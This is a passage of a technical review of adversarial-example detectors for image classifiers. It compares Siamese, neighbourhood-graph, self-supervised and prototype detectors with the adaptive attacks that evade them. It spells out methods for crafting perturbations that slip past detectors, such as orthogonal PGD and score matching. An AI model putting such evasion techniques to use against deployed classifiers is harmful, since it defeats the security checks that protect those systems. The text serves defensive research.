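Adam and colleagues also attacked both networks at once, in a test where the classifier had extra noise-removing networks between its layers. The strongest attack fooled the classifier on 70.2% of digits. The researchers subtracted the detector's accuracy of 63.5% from this figure and concluded that less than 7% of the perturbed images got past the whole system. The subtraction is valid only if 63.5% is the share of all perturbed images that both fooled the classifier and were detected. If it is the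 share of perturbed images that the detector flagged, and the detector did equally well on successful and failed attacks, about a quarter got through.

### What happens as classes multiply

Digits are an easy case, with ten classes that look quite different. Khalil (2022), in *Developing a Robust Defensive System Against First Order Adversarial Attacks*, a master's thesis at the University of Windsor, applied Siamese networks to harder image sets as well. ("First-order" attacks are those that use gradients.) Khalil calls this the first attempt to detect such attacks with Siamese networks, although AEPECKER had already used one against two gradient-based attacks in 2018. The reported accuracies against black-box attacks fall steeply:

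| Image set | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 57.98% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 in its standard form | 34.4% |

The thesis's abstract does not define "accuracy", so the 34.4% reported for ImageNet could mean several things. If accuracy is the share of perturbed images flagged, the detector missed about two thirds of the attacks. If it is the share of correct decisions on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, the detector did worse than guessing, which would score 50%. That seems unlikely. Accuracy could also be the share of perturbed images that the system labelled correctly. In that case, 34.4% is far better than chance among 1,000 classes, but it is not a detection rate. The abstract also gives no false positive rate, so its figures are not comparable with those of other detectors.

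The number of classes is plausibly one cause of the fall. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so the 5-point drop between them must have another cause, most likely that photographs vary more than digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a better comparison because both contain colour photographs of the same small size, and accuracy drops by 36 points between them. But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, which makes each class harder to learn.

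More classes would make a grouping detector less accurate. The groups would lie closer together, so more clean images would fall nearest to the wrong group. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could also choose a similar class, such as another breed of dog, and the embedding would then need to move only a short distance to match the false label.

### Detectors that learn from examples of attacks

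A detector can reduce this dependence on classes by ignoring them and learning what the surroundings of a perturbed image look like. In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (2021), Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues stored clean reference images with a perturbed copy of each. For CIFAR-10, they set aside 5,000 clean images.

The detector takes an input's embedding from the classifier's last hidden layer. It finds the five nearest reference images, then the five nearest to each of those, and builds a graph from the closest of them. It links the input to every reference image in the graph. For two reference images i and j at distance d, it computes the strength of the link as

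Aᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−t·d + θ)),

and keeps the link if the strength reaches a cut-off. Training sets the numbers t and θ. With t = −2 and θ = −4, for instance, a pair at distance 1 has a strength of 0.88 and a pair at distance 3 has a strength of 0.12. A graph attention network, which combines information along the links and learns how much weight to give each neighbour, then decides whether the graph belongs to a clean or a perturbed image.

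The results depend heavily on whether the detector was trained on the attack. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10. CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack, and Square is a black-box attack that uses random search.

| Attack in the test | Trained on the same attack | Trained on CW only |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Square | 98.8% | 94.7% |
| PGD | 91.4% | 63.1% |
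| AutoAttack | 84.0% | 58.5% |

The detector did little better than guessing against an unfamiliar PGD attack. It kept more of its performance on ImageNet, where the area under the curve for PGD fell from 98.4% to 89.6%. This suggests that a detector that does not group images by class can still work when there are many classes. Performance also depends on the stored attacks. When Abusnaina and colleagues kept only clean images in the reference set, the area for PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.4% to 85.6%, even though the graph network was still trained on perturbed images.

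For their adaptive test, Abusnaina and colleagues added a term to the CW attack that pushes the input's embedding away from the perturbed images in its graph. The attacker knows the method and the reference images but not the detector's weights, and so cannot compute gradients through the graph network. This is a grey-box attack in NIST's terms, though Abusnaina and colleagues call it white-box. It was hardly stronger than the ordinary CW attack. The detector's area under the ROC curve was 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 86.5% on ImageNet, compared with 89.7% and 86.1% against ordinary CW.

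SimCat, another detector from 2021, needs far fewer examples of attacks. Moayeri and Feizi, in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, used SimCLR, a network that learns from images without labels. Its training makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours, and brings their embeddings together while pushing other images away. SimCat leaves this network as it is and learns only a flat boundary between clean and perturbed embeddings. It flags an image if

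w·φ(x) + b > 0,

where φ(x) is the SimCLR embedding of 2,048 numbers, and w and b come from training. The detector thus has 2,049 numbers to learn and no stored images to search.

Moayeri and Feizi chose SimCLR because distances in its embedding space follow human judgement. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average distance between an image and its perturbed version correlated at 0.85 with how often people noticed the change.

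On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, SimCat detected PGD perturbations with an L∞ budget of 8/255 at 82.5% accuracy after training on five perturbed images and their originals. (The paper's abstract gives this figure as over 85%.) A boundary drawn through the features of an ordinary classifier reached only 68.6% with five pairs. With fifty pairs, SimCat reached 94.2%. ImageNet was much harder. With 25 examples from each of eight attacks, SimCat was right 74.3% of the time on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, where guessing gives 50%. It generalised fairly well to new attacks, averaging 71.1% when trained on 20 examples of each of seven attacks and tested on the eighth.

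The adaptive test gave the attacker full access to both the classifier and SimCat. Starting from images that were already perturbed, the attacker used PGD with an additional L2 budget of 2.0 to increase the errors of both. SimCat detected 39% of the resulting images. Moayeri and Feizi then trained the boundary on such attacks, which took only about fifteen minutes and raised detection to 72% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. This is one of the better adaptive results for a detector of this kind. However, the ImageNet version gets roughly a quarter of its ordinary decisions wrong, so it would flag far too many clean images to serve as an automatic gate.

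### Detectors that learn from clean images alone

Both of those detectors need examples of attacks in advance, but BEYOND, introduced in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), does not. It also needs no stored images at run time, because it creates an input's neighbours by altering the input. Clean examples are used earlier, to train the network that evaluates the neighbours and to set the thresholds. That network is usually SimSiam ("simple Siamese"), which learns without labels to give altered versions of the same image similar embeddings.

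The detector makes 50 altered copies of each input by flipping, cropping, shifting colours and removing colour. It then makes two checks:

- **Labels.** A small classifier on top of SimSiam labels each copy. The detector flags the input if too few copies receive the label that the main classifier gave the input.
- **Embeddings.** The detector measures the cosine between the embedding of the input and that of each copy. It flags the input if too few copies are close to it.

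Both thresholds come from clean images alone. Requiring only a certain number of copies to agree helps reduce the false positives that the triplet detector produced. On ImageNet, the main classifier was right 80.9% of the time and the SimSiam classifier 68.3%, so a rule that flagged every disagreement between them on the same images would flag at least 12.6% of clean inputs.

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in the version for the machine learning conference ICML, give a mathematical argument for the second check. Let f be the embedding network, W an alteration such as a crop, and δ the perturbation. For small changes, the perturbation moves the embedding of the image by some vector ε and that of its altered copy by another vector m. The clean image and its copy had nearly the same embedding to begin with, so the gap between the perturbed versions is about

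‖ε − m‖ ≥ ‖ε‖ − ‖m‖.

If ε has length 1.0 and the alteration weakens the perturbation so that m has length 0.3, the gap is at least 0.7, compared with nearly zero for a clean image. This argument assumes that a perturbation made for the classifier also moves SimSiam's embedding considerably, and that the alteration weakens the perturbation. An informed attacker will try to make both assumptions false.

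Against attacks that ignored the detector, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, BEYOND had these detection rates:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 86.2% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
| PGD | 82.8% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| CW | 91.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 90.9% | 84.3% |

BEYOND does not show Khalil's steep fall between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, probably because it compares an input with its own copies, so how closely the classes crowd together matters little. A test of other embedding networks supports this explanation. Two networks trained to pull images towards cluster centres did somewhat worse than SimSiam on CIFAR-10. He, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the two networks learning similarity to a centre instead of similarity between an image and its copies.

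BEYOND should be hard for informed attackers to evade because passing one of its two checks makes it harder to pass the other. The perturbation has to be strong enough to survive the alterations and give the copies the wrong label, but weak enough to keep the embeddings close together. In the tests, attacks on either check alone succeeded, while attacks on both made less progress because their gradients partly cancelled out.

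This protection holds only for small budgets. He, Yang and colleagues ran two versions of Orthogonal-PGD. The first adjusts each step as in the attack on ContraNet, and the second chooses at each step whether to work against the classifier or the detector. The table gives the share of attacks that failed on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Defence and attack | L∞ budget 0.01 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
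|---|---|---|
| BEYOND, first version | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| BEYOND, second version | 79.6% | 8.0% |
| BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier, first version | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier, second version | 95.8% | 91.5% |

At the larger budget, BEYOND on its own failed to stop 92% of the attacks in the second version. Four other detectors in the same comparison did worse, stopping at most 0.4% of attacks in either version. The comparison leaves out ContraNet, an earlier detector by two of the same researchers, which stopped 38% of the strongest attacks at the same budget and false positive rate.

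The figures for the combination with adversarial training are probably too high. AutoAttack, which ignored the detector, failed against similar combinations only 81% to 84% of the time. An attacker who knows about the detector can also ignore it, so an adaptive attack that does worse than AutoAttack is not the best available. Adding BEYOND to one adversarially trained classifier raised the reported accuracy on clean images from 92.2% to 92.8%, but only because the measure counts rejecting a misclassified image as a correct answer.

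U-CAN is closer to the grouping algorithm. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, leave the classifier unchanged and attach a small network to each of several layers. Each one compresses the layer's output into an embedding of length 1, and training on clean images gives every class a centre on the resulting sphere. The training objective, ArcFace, comes from face recognition. If θⱼ is the angle between an image's embedding and the centre of class j, and y is the correct class, the loss is −log P, with

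P = exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / [exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s·cos θⱼ)].

The constant s sets the scale, and m is a margin that makes the correct class look further away than it is. With a margin of 30°, an image 40° from its centre scores cos 70° = 0.34 instead of cos 40° = 0.77. Training therefore keeps pulling the image towards the right centre even after that centre is the nearest one, which makes the groups tighter and the gaps between them wider. Mizrahi and colleagues expect a perturbation to show up more clearly against such groups.

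U-CAN supplies embeddings, and an existing detector makes the decision. The team tried it with deep k-nearest neighbours and with deep neural rejection, which places a separate classifier on several layers and rejects an input when their outputs are inconsistent. They tested three classifiers on each of three image sets: CIFAR-10, 45 species of mammal, and six classes from ImageNet. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of perturbed images flagged with the share of flagged images that were really perturbed. These are the averages at a budget of 8/255:

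| Detector | Fast gradient sign | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 84.4% | 90.9% | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 72.8% | 86.4% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| The same with U-CAN | 76.9% | 91.7% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Deep neural rejection | 68.9% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| The same with U-CAN | 79.7% | 95.1% | 88.3% | 85.8% |

U-CAN improved both detectors against every attack, which is good evidence that tighter groups help. The absolute F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags everything scores 66.7% if half of the test images are perturbed. Many of the individual results for deep neural rejection without U-CAN are within one percentage point of that. F1 also doesn't show the false positive rate. On the same balanced test, a score of about 86% could mean that a detector catches 79% of attacks and flags 5% of clean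 images, or that it catches 90% and flags 20%.

Mizrahi and colleagues picked the threshold with the highest F1 score for each combination of detector, attack, classifier and image set. An operator would need examples of the attack to do that, so the results overstate what a detector built from clean images alone would achieve. They report no attack aimed at U-CAN itself, and they leave open whether it would work in a task with many classes when the attacker aims for the class nearest to the true one.

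Other recent designs use prototypes differently. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Li et al., 2024) trains a network without labels to link related images to the same or a similar prototype. *KoALA* (2025) compares an image with the class prototypes under two measures, one sensitive to small shifts across many coordinates of the embedding and the other to shifts in a few. It then checks whether both measures give the same label. The idea is that a perturbation will seldom fool two such different measures in the same way, much as Adam and colleagues hoped that it would seldom fool two different networks.

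### Judging a batch instead of a single input

A detector can also compare a whole batch of inputs with clean data. Each perturbed image may look only slightly unusual, but a consistent shift across many of them is easier to establish. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical test of this kind. The test flagged 81.8% of batches of only ten images under an adaptive PGD attack that was also designed to minimise the detection statistic, and larger batches were easier to detect.

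This is a stronger result against adaptive attacks than most single-input detectors have achieved, but the task is easier. The test does not identify which images in a batch are perturbed, and detection becomes harder as the share of clean images rises. An attacker who needs only one success could hide a single perturbed image among ordinary traffic. Batch testing therefore suits an operator who wants to know whether an attack is under way, but it cannot replace a check on each input.

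### Retraining, reuse and attack data

Supporters of these detectors claim three practical advantages: the classifier needs no retraining, the same detector can protect different classifiers, and some designs need no examples of attacks. The first holds for all five main designs, although it does not always save computation. Mizrahi and colleagues trained their classifiers for 250 passes through the data and the added U-CAN layers for up to 1,500. The designs differ more on the other two points:

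| Detector | Attack examples needed | Work needed for a new classifier with the same labels |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet agreement | None | Perhaps a new threshold |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | One per reference image, plus training data | New embeddings, stored attacks and graph network |
| SimCat | A few for each kind of attack | Perhaps none, since its network is separate |
| BEYOND | None | New thresholds |
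| U-CAN | None for training | New layers |

A detector is easiest to reuse across classifiers when its embeddings come from a separate network. A detector that uses the classifier's own layers has learned that classifier's features, and another classifier's features will be arranged differently. *GraphRectify* (2026) adapts such a detector from one classifier to another without changing either classifier. This avoids building a detector from scratch, but the operator still has to generate new PGD examples against each new classifier.

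## The case against: attackers can target the detector too

With a detector in place, an attacker must find an input that is close to the original, fools the classifier and also passes the detector's check. Critics argue that if the attacker can use the detector's gradients, the detector may force a larger change to the input but seldom prevents the attack.

The usual way to write such an attack is as a single objective. Let L(x′) be a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and let s(x′) be the detector's suspicion score. The attacker looks for the input x′ that

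minimises L(x′) + λ·s(x′), subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where the weight λ sets how much evading the detector counts against fooling the classifier. Against a Siamese detector, s can be the distance between the two embeddings. The designer needed a distance with useful gradients in order to train the network, and the attacker can use the same gradients.

### A worked example

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, a and b, and the classifier's score is 2a + b. The classifier picks the true class when the score is positive. The clean input is (0.4, 0.2), which scores 1.0. The detector flags any change in a of more than 0.2 in either direction.

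An attacker who ignores the detector changes a twice as much as b, because a has twice the effect on the score. The shortest change that lowers the score to −0.1 ends at (−0.04, −0.02) and has length 0.49. The detector flags this change because a has moved by 0.44.

An attacker trying to evade the detector moves a by only 0.2 and compensates by moving b by 0.7. This attack ends at (0.2, −0.5), where the score is again −0.1. Its length is √(0.2² + 0.7²), or about 0.73, and the detector does not flag it.

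The detector works if the budget is 0.6, because every allowed change either leaves the label correct or triggers the alarm, but it fails if the budget is 0.8. It would flag the first attack under either budget, so testing it with that attack alone would not show whether it works. The value of a real detector depends on how much it lengthens the shortest successful attack and whether that longer attack still fits within the budget.

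### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested whether attackers could evade ten detectors from seven papers. None was a Siamese network, though one compared inputs with known clean examples. They considered three attackers. The first did not know a detector existed, the second had the weights of both the classifier and the detector, and the third knew the type of detector but had to train a substitute on different data. Every attack aimed for a particular wrong label, and they measured robustness mainly by the average L2 size of the successful changes.

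| Group | Attacks that ignored the detector | Attacks with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Three second networks trained to recognise perturbed images | Two caught at least 98% on MNIST; the third caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | All evaded; changes 10% to 13% larger on MNIST, and 34% larger on CIFAR-10 for the third |
| Three methods based on principal components, the main patterns of variation in the data | One worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10; another caught 62% on MNIST at its first stage, with 37% false positives | Restricting changes to the main components evaded the first; the third left the classifier easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
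| Two statistical comparisons with clean data | One missed whole sets of perturbed images; the other worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | The second evaded on MNIST, with changes 86% larger |
| Randomising the network, or blurring the image | Randomising caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10; blurring undid 80% of weak attacks | Both evaded; changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10 for randomising, and no larger for blurring |

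On CIFAR-10, all the successful changes remained too small to see. Detectors that used a second network were the least effective group. This didn't surprise Carlini and Wagner, who reasoned that an adversarial example that can fool one network can also fool two.

Kernel density estimation, one of the two statistical methods, was the most similar to the similarity detectors. It measures how close the output of the classifier's last hidden layer is to the outputs for training images with the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical of their wrong class than the originals did of their right one, even though the attack was not designed to achieve this. The method did better on MNIST, where evading it raised the average change to an image from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice.

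A detector can also look better on MNIST than it is, for reasons unrelated to attacks. One of the methods based on principal components seemed to find a clear difference between clean and perturbed digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the image border, which is almost always blank in clean digits but has faint marks after ordinary attacks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border.

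The detector that randomises the network was the hardest to defeat. It runs the classifier many times with different parts switched off at random, and flags an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge of the detector added its score to the classifier's loss, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images because the score and the loss differed so much in scale that no fixed weight suited both. Their second attack dropped the score and looked for changes that fooled many randomised copies of the classifier at once. It succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a fairly robust defence.

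Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little. In one test, the attacker and the defender each trained a network on half of the data, and 98% of the examples made against the attacker's network also fooled the defender's. The perturbations had to be only 4% larger than those needed for transfer between undefended networks.

### Imitating clean inputs

Detectors often depend on a pattern in the standard attacks, and an attacker who knows the pattern can avoid it. One example is a statistical test that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann published in 2019. It compares an image with noisy copies of itself, so it belongs with the processed-copy detectors, although it compares the classifier's raw scores (its outputs before they are converted to probabilities) and doesn't use a Siamese network. Noise tends to push the scores of an adversarial image back towards the true class, while the scores of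 a clean image drift in no particular direction. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann reported a detection rate of 99% at a false positive rate of 1% on CIFAR-10.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, first strengthened the detector by replacing the fixed test with a small neural network that took the image's raw scores and the average scores for 256 noisy copies. They then recorded the average scores of clean images in each class, with and without noise, and searched for perturbed images whose scores matched the record for the wrong class. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the original test caught at most 2.2% of these images, and the network at most 1.6%. Both detectors therefore flagged perturbed images less often than clean ones.

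Hosseini and colleagues found that training the detector on the new attack gave little protection against attacks aimed at the retrained detector. The retrained detector caught 62.7% of the imitations, but when they added its loss to the attack, the detection rate fell to 1.7%. They then repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and training it on 1,000 of the results. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of the attacks aimed at it.

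This is strong evidence that raw scores do not separate clean from perturbed images. It is weaker evidence against retraining in general, because the detector received only twenty numbers per image (ten scores with noise and ten without), and a network that takes the whole image as input has far more to learn from.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known techniques to break the same statistical test and twelve other defences. All thirteen came from leading machine learning conferences, and almost all of their designers had already tried adaptive attacks. But the designers had adapted those attacks poorly, often by reusing one that had worked against an earlier defence.

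The statistical test's score can be split into two parts, one that is large if noise often changes the label and another that is large if the classifier is unusually confident. Attacks that search for the smallest change stop just past the boundary between two labels, where a little noise can reverse the result. PGD pushes far beyond the boundary and makes the classifier unusually confident. The test catches both kinds of attack, but only because each makes one part of the score large.

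A better attack aims for the middle. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image x_t from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²,

where z(·) is the list of raw scores. An image that matches the scores of a real member of the wrong class is neither too fragile nor too confident. The detector had an advertised detection rate of 71.4% in this setting, but it caught only 17% of these images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. Once the attack also averaged over the noise, the rate fell to zero.

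The same idea could defeat any detector that compares embeddings. If z is an embedding instead of a list of scores, a successful attack gives the perturbed image the same embedding as a clean image of the wrong class, so a detector that measures the distance to known examples cannot tell the two apart. The attack may be more difficult against an adversarially trained classifier, whose scores are harder to match, but Tramèr and colleagues left that case open.

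Another of the thirteen defences compared an input with clean data more directly. Its classifier was built from generative networks, which reconstruct the image once for each possible label. The defence rejected an input if its label probabilities differed too much from the average for training images of that class. The classifier used new random numbers on each run, and Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it mislabelled the same unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore sometimes succeed by submitting one image repeatedly.

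Tramèr and colleagues generally advise attackers to target the parts of a defence that matter and to keep the attack simple. If a processing step has no gradient, the attacker can often substitute a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Both points are relevant to AEPECKER, whose designers tested an informed attacker but did not aim the attack at the Siamese network. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks need tuning by hand and cannot be automated, though they wrote this before AI systems could write attack code.

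### Deep k-nearest neighbours

A detector can try to deny the attacker a gradient by replacing the final comparison with a vote. Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed, works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and store the output of every layer.
2. For a new input, find its k nearest training images at each layer.
3. Choose the label with the most support among these neighbours, and count how many neighbours carry a different label.
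4. Compare that count with the counts for a set of clean images kept aside for calibration. The share of calibration images with at least as many dissenting neighbours is the input's credibility.

The detector flags inputs with low credibility. An input's credibility is the share of calibration images that had at least as many neighbours from other classes, so it is 0.02 if 15 of 750 calibration images did. The detector's designers tried an adaptive attack that altered an input so that the first layer's output resembled its output for an image from another class, but the attack rarely worked.

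Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found a way round the missing gradient. A stored image has a vote if its distance d from the input is at most some cut-off η, and no vote otherwise, so a small movement of the input usually changes nothing. They replaced this all-or-nothing vote with a smooth one, equivalent to

1 / (1 + exp(α(d − η))).

With α = 4, an image exactly at the cut-off counts as half a vote, one 0.5 closer counts as 0.88, and one 0.5 further away counts as 0.12. The attacker can now follow a gradient that moves the input towards stored images of the wrong class at every layer, then check the result against the real vote.

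On MNIST with k = 75, the system labelled 98.8% of clean digits correctly. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, its accuracy was 88.9% under the designers' own attack and 17.4% under the new one. An attack that penalised the L2 size of the change, without a fixed limit, reduced accuracy to zero with an average change of 2.16.

The trade-off in the worked example also applies to credibility. Credibility averaged 0.66 for clean digits and 0.05 for the smallest L2 attacks, so a threshold would have caught many of those attacks. When the attacker allowed larger changes, averaging about 3.4, accuracy stayed below 1% but credibility rose to 0.38. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that no threshold would catch these images without rejecting many clean digits. However, changes of that size can be visible, and a few altered the digit a person would read, such as a 4 with its top closed to resemble a 9.

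The later *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) keeps the nearest-neighbour vote but takes the features from a network trained to be insensitive to small changes. The defence now depends mainly on that network rather than on the comparison.

### Why balancing two goals can fail

By 2021, many papers on detectors included an attack with a combined objective and reported that it had failed. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that the objective was often at fault. A weighted sum rewards progress toward fooling either the classifier or the detector, even if that one is already fooled. The search can then use up the perturbation budget making an image far less suspicious to the detector than necessary while the classifier still labels it correctly, a problem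 they call perturbation waste.

The two-number example shows how narrow the right balance can be. Give the attacker a budget of 0.8, which is enough, and let the objective be the classifier's score plus λ times the change in a:

| Weight λ | Change in a | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | −0.70 | Wrong label, but flagged |
| 1.8 | 0.16 | −0.10 | Wrong label, passes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | Passes, but the label is still correct |

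Only weights between about 1.74 and 1.87 produce a successful attack. A researcher who tried weights of 1, 2 and 5 would conclude that the detector was secure. Finding the right weight is harder in a real network because it can change during the search.

Bryniarski and colleagues devised two versions of the attack that don't use the weight. In the selective version, each step works on the classifier until the label is wrong, and then on the detector for as long as the label stays wrong. The attacker spends no further effort on a goal that is already met. The orthogonal version, which Yang and colleagues used against ContraNet under the name Orthogonal-PGD, subtracts from each step the part that would affect the other goal, to avoid undoing earlier progress. In the example, such a step changes only b.

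They attacked four detectors that no one had yet broken. The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier that attacks tend to reproduce, and flags an input whose internal features are too similar to a stored signature. It is a similarity detector in reverse, in which a match is the warning sign. The other three look at the outputs of hidden layers, at disagreement between two related networks, and at differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the chosen wrong label and passed the detector, taking the better version for the first three detectors. On the last, they ran only the orthogonal version, to save computation:

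| Detector | Original test, 5% false positives | L∞ budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Hidden layers | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Disagreement between networks | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The last column is the most damaging because most attacks would still get through even if the operator threw away half of all clean images. The result for neighbouring pixels is slightly less direct than the others, since Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a simpler final stage.

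Neither version was always better. Against the hidden-layer detector at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack only 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, so withstanding one of these attacks is a useful test of a detector, but an attack designed for that detector may still succeed.

### Training the detector on attacks against it

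Defenders have responded with adversarial training, the defense that works best for classifiers. Nakka and Salzmann's *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) is an early example, and also one of the few papers to attack a similarity network directly. Its classifier matches each image to a dictionary of generated pictures, several for each class. The detector, trained with a contrastive loss with a margin of 1, uses one feature extractor to compare the input with the best-matching picture. If the classifier labels a perturbed shirt as a bag, the best match should be a picture of a bag, which looks nothing like the shirt.

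An attacker who knew this strategy but not the detector's weights had little success, and the detector's area under the ROC curve stayed above 96% on three image sets. When the attacker also had the weights, a strong attack got past the detector every time on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), while the fast gradient sign method succeeded at most 2.8% of the time. The detector's two matching branches thus gave it no special protection.

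Nakka and Salzmann then trained the detector on fresh attacks against itself, and the strong attack's success rate fell to 8.0% on MNIST and 27.2% on Fashion-MNIST. They gave no such results for colour photographs. The reported success rates probably understate what an attacker could do, because the attack's second stage targets only the detector, without checking whether the classifier's label remains wrong. An attack that pursued both goals together might do better.

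Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, applied the idea on a larger scale. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a full-sized image network as the detector. In each round it runs Orthogonal-PGD against both networks, labels the results as adversarial, and updates the detector on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes from ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255.

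Before this training, the detectors had learned from ordinary PGD examples and detected them with an area under the ROC curve of 100%. Against Orthogonal-PGD, the area was close to zero for most of them, so the perturbed images nearly always scored as less suspicious than the clean ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, Bryniarski and colleagues' two attacks succeeded 84% to 99% of the time on average, depending on the image set. After training, the averages were between 0% and 2%, and the highest single success rate was 6%. Most of the detectors also worked with classifiers other than the one they had trained with.

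There is reason to doubt this result, which at face value is the best for any detector against a fully informed attacker. Lapid and colleagues report that attacks became less successful as the budget grew. That cannot be true of the best possible attack, because an attacker with a large budget can also use any change allowed under a smaller one. At smaller budgets the success rate reached 17% in some cases, so an attacker allowed 16/255 should have succeeded at least that often in the same cases. The search evidently missed some attacks that exist, and the total number it missed is unknown.

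Lapid and colleagues also report that, after training, the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps. They take this as a sign of robustness, but an attack can stall for other reasons. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had a loss so jagged that its gradients were almost useless to an attacker. Its designers reported that an adversarially trained version kept 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues cut that to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near each image. A comparable test of RADAR would help show whether its detectors are robust or whether the attack only stalled because the gradients were uninformative.

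Other detectors with similar training have done less well. Under adaptive attack, SimCat caught 72% of perturbed images, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught at most 39% on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. The detectors and attacks differ too much for a ranking, but with results this varied, RADAR's near-perfect score looks more like an exception than a general property of the method. Training a detector this way also takes substantially more computation than ordinary adversarial training, so Lapid and colleagues used only 50 ImageNet classes.

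### Attackers with partial knowledge

Another reply is that a detector may withstand attack if the attacker cannot use its gradients. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) treat a classifier as moving each image through a space, block by block, until images of different classes lie apart. A perturbed image has to leave the path of its true class and join the path of another. For each block, the detector records the size of the movement and its direction relative to a fixed line. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then uses these measurements to classify the image as clean or perturbed. Decision trees split on thresholds, so they have no gradient for an attacker to follow.

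Karkar and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, both with full access to the classifier. The first attacker learned only whether the detector had flagged each attempt, and turned 6.8% of the detected adversarial images into undetected ones, compared with 12.9% for a rival detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the averages for clean classes. The second attacker could directly target the measurements the detector used, and made 14% of the detected images undetected. The detector had caught nearly all successful attacks before, so detection fell to about 85% at worst.

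That is a good result, but both attackers had only partial knowledge of the detector. The measurements are smooth functions of the image, even though the forest is not, so an attacker could try to match the whole path of a clean image from the wrong class, much as Tramèr and colleagues matched raw scores. Karkar and colleagues do not report such a test.

### A re-test from 2025

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, tests several detectors against the same attack by an attacker with full knowledge. It also proposes a detector that compares two sets of features for the same image. Several small "student" networks learn to imitate the features of a larger "teacher" network, using clean images only. The students imitate the teacher poorly on unfamiliar kinds of images, and the size of the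 mismatch is the suspicion score.

Rojas tested it alongside three older detectors, one based on a generative network and two on the statistics of the classifier's features. The attack used the combined objective with twelve different weights, an L∞ budget of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 10%:

| Image set | New detector | Older detectors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Attack failed | Attack failed |
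| SVHN | Attack succeeded about 20% of the time | Attack succeeded almost every time |
| CIFAR-10 | Bypassed | All bypassed |
| ImageNet | Bypassed | Both of those tested bypassed |

These results match the worked example. On MNIST, the new detector's score rose well before the perturbation was large enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy, so an attacker had little chance of fooling the classifier without being detected. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, much smaller perturbations fooled the classifier, and the attacker could stay below the detector's threshold.

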